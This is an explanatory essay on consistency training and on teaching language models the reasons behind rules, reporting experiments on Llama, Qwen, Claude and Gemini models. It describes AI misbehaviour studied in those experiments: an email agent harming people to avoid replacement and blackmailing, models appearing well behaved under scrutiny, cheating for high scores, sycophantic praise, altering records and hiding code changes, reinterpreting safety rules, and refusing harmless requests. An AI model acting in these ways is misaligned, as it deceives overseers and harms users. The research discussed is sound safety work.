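
Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, proposed making consistency a general aim of training. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, so it cannot detect when a model's conduct in one conversation contradicts its description of itself in another. They would score the two together, for instance giving 0 if the conduct and description are consistent and −1 if they are not. Developers could then raise the score by changing the description or, as Peters's manager does, the conduct.

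Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), a team with some of the same members, built on this proposal and tried both in *Self-CTRL*. They began with a Llama model that said it would not respond to requests involving cultural stereotypes, but then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers. They asked the model for its rule about a type of request and, separately, had it answer a request of that type. A jury of language models scored how well the answer fitted the rule, and the team used reinforcement learning to reward a good fit.

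To measure how informative the rules were, they had another model predict refusals with and without seeing them:

gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if a rule raises accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, the gain is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. A negative gain means the rule made the predictions worse.

| What training changed | Harmful attacks that succeeded (%) | Model refused when its rule implied it would (%) | Gain from seeing the rule |
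|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 36 | −0.09 |
| The rules | less than 15 | 92 | 0.81 |
| The conduct | 0.5 | 62 | −0.29 |
| Both | 3.5 | 91 | 0.66 |

Changing the conduct made the model much safer, although the model now refused 10 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. But the rules still misled the outside model, probably because they were so vague that different readers applied them differently. In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded good conduct without showing the judge any stated rule, and the resulting model did slightly better on the refusal test. It is therefore doubtful how far the model's own rule governed what it did.

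Pres and colleagues found that models trained this way often ended up saying only that they follow the principle "be safe", which is vague enough to fit almost any conduct. A model that refused everything and said so would also be consistent. They had to add other rewards and ask for specific rules to prevent such results.

### When both are wrong

Even a specific description of a model's reasons can match its behavior when both are bad. For example, a model might praise every essay, even flawed ones, and explain that praise always helps writers. The explanation would fit the behavior, but it would be false because praise doesn't always help writers.

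The *Position* paper discusses a more serious case, in which a model becomes consistent by following an unsafe policy, such as appearing well behaved under scrutiny. A stable picture of itself might help the model work out when someone is testing it. Pres and colleagues answer that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. This is possible, but training can reward accurate descriptions only of behaviour that appears during training, and a model that behaves well under scrutiny might not show its unsafe behaviour then.

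A related kind of training has made sycophancy worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models with planted faults and trained them to give consistent outputs, without asking for self-descriptions. Cheating to get a high score fell in 63 per cent of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent. This is probably because the cheating varied a lot, while nearly all the sycophantic replies followed the same pattern of validation and praise, which the training strengthened. The average effect on sycophancy was large in a base Llama model and close to zero in the version already trained to be an assistant. A model that praises most essays could likewise become more consistent by dropping its occasional criticism.

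### Teaching a model why

Developers can instead start with reasons they endorse and train the model on those. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave and which the company uses to train them. The earlier version was a list of separate principles, while the new one mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps strict rules for some cases where the stakes are especially high. For instance, Anthropic asks Claude to give priority to not undermining human oversight, because training may have left current models with mistaken beliefs or bad values.

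*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis behind this approach, which is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in situations the rule does not cover. The opposing hypothesis is that more detailed rules would work better because values are too vague.

If this kind of training succeeds, the model might be able to recite the reason, it might behave in new cases as the reason would lead us to expect, or the reason might cause its behaviour.

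Reciting reasons is the easiest thing to train a model to do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution and worried that the models would only memorise its content. Models that remembered more of the content also tended to blackmail less often in a test, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

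### Do reasons generalise better than examples?

The clearest test of behaviour in new cases comes from Li and colleagues, who trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents appealed to affordability and the other to American values. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. The copy given the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. When training examples fit several reasons, the reason given with them can therefore change how the model behaves in new cases. This might help with the flawed essay, where the same training record fits all four explanations of the praise.

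The same team tested the method on an AI agent that handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by causing harm. Training on documents that explained the principles, and then on example conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent. But with far more examples, the second model did about as well without the documents.

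Kutasov and colleagues compared reasons with examples more directly. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down a chance to do something unethical. Misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which the assistant advised a *user* facing a dilemma worked just as well with a small fraction of the data, although they looked much less like the tests.

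The comparison is slightly confounded, because the researchers got transcripts with better reasoning by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, for example to oppose deception, and these may have improved the replies in other ways. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also reports that example conversations were effective in giving Gemini 3 Flash traits that carried over to unfamiliar situations, so examples alone may sometimes be enough. Success on one set of tests does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere, and Anthropic has since described simulations in which agents altered records or hid a code change.

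Giving a model reasons does not always work better than giving it more rules. Li and colleagues added either explanations of the underlying values or an equal length of more detailed rules to a set of five rules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The explanations were better at preventing a failure in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm, and so could state a rule without being guided by it. In one model, this failure fell from 20 to 2 per cent with explanations, but only to 12 per cent with more rules.

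### Does the reason produce the conduct?

The two cheese models differed only in the documents they were trained on, so the documents changed what the models later preferred. But the documents might have done this by giving each model a new habit. A child who hears why lying is wrong may grow up honest without thinking of those reasons when she tells the truth.

Peters considers a similar case, in which a doctor learns the reasons for a practice, follows it until it becomes intuitive, and eventually forgets the reasons. He holds that her intuition can still rest on those reasons, and contrasts this with AI systems that find correlations in data by themselves. Training on explained values weakens this contrast, because the explanations shape what the network learns. Graff would presumably reply that a network can absorb an explanation without sharing the concerns that make the explanation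 matter.

A further experiment could show whether the affordability model responds to price or has only learned to prefer things that are usually cheap. Researchers could tell it that taxis in a certain city cost less than buses. If price is its reason, it should now prefer the taxi. Researchers could then look for an internal state that represents the price and check whether changing that state, without changing the prompt, makes the model prefer the bus again.
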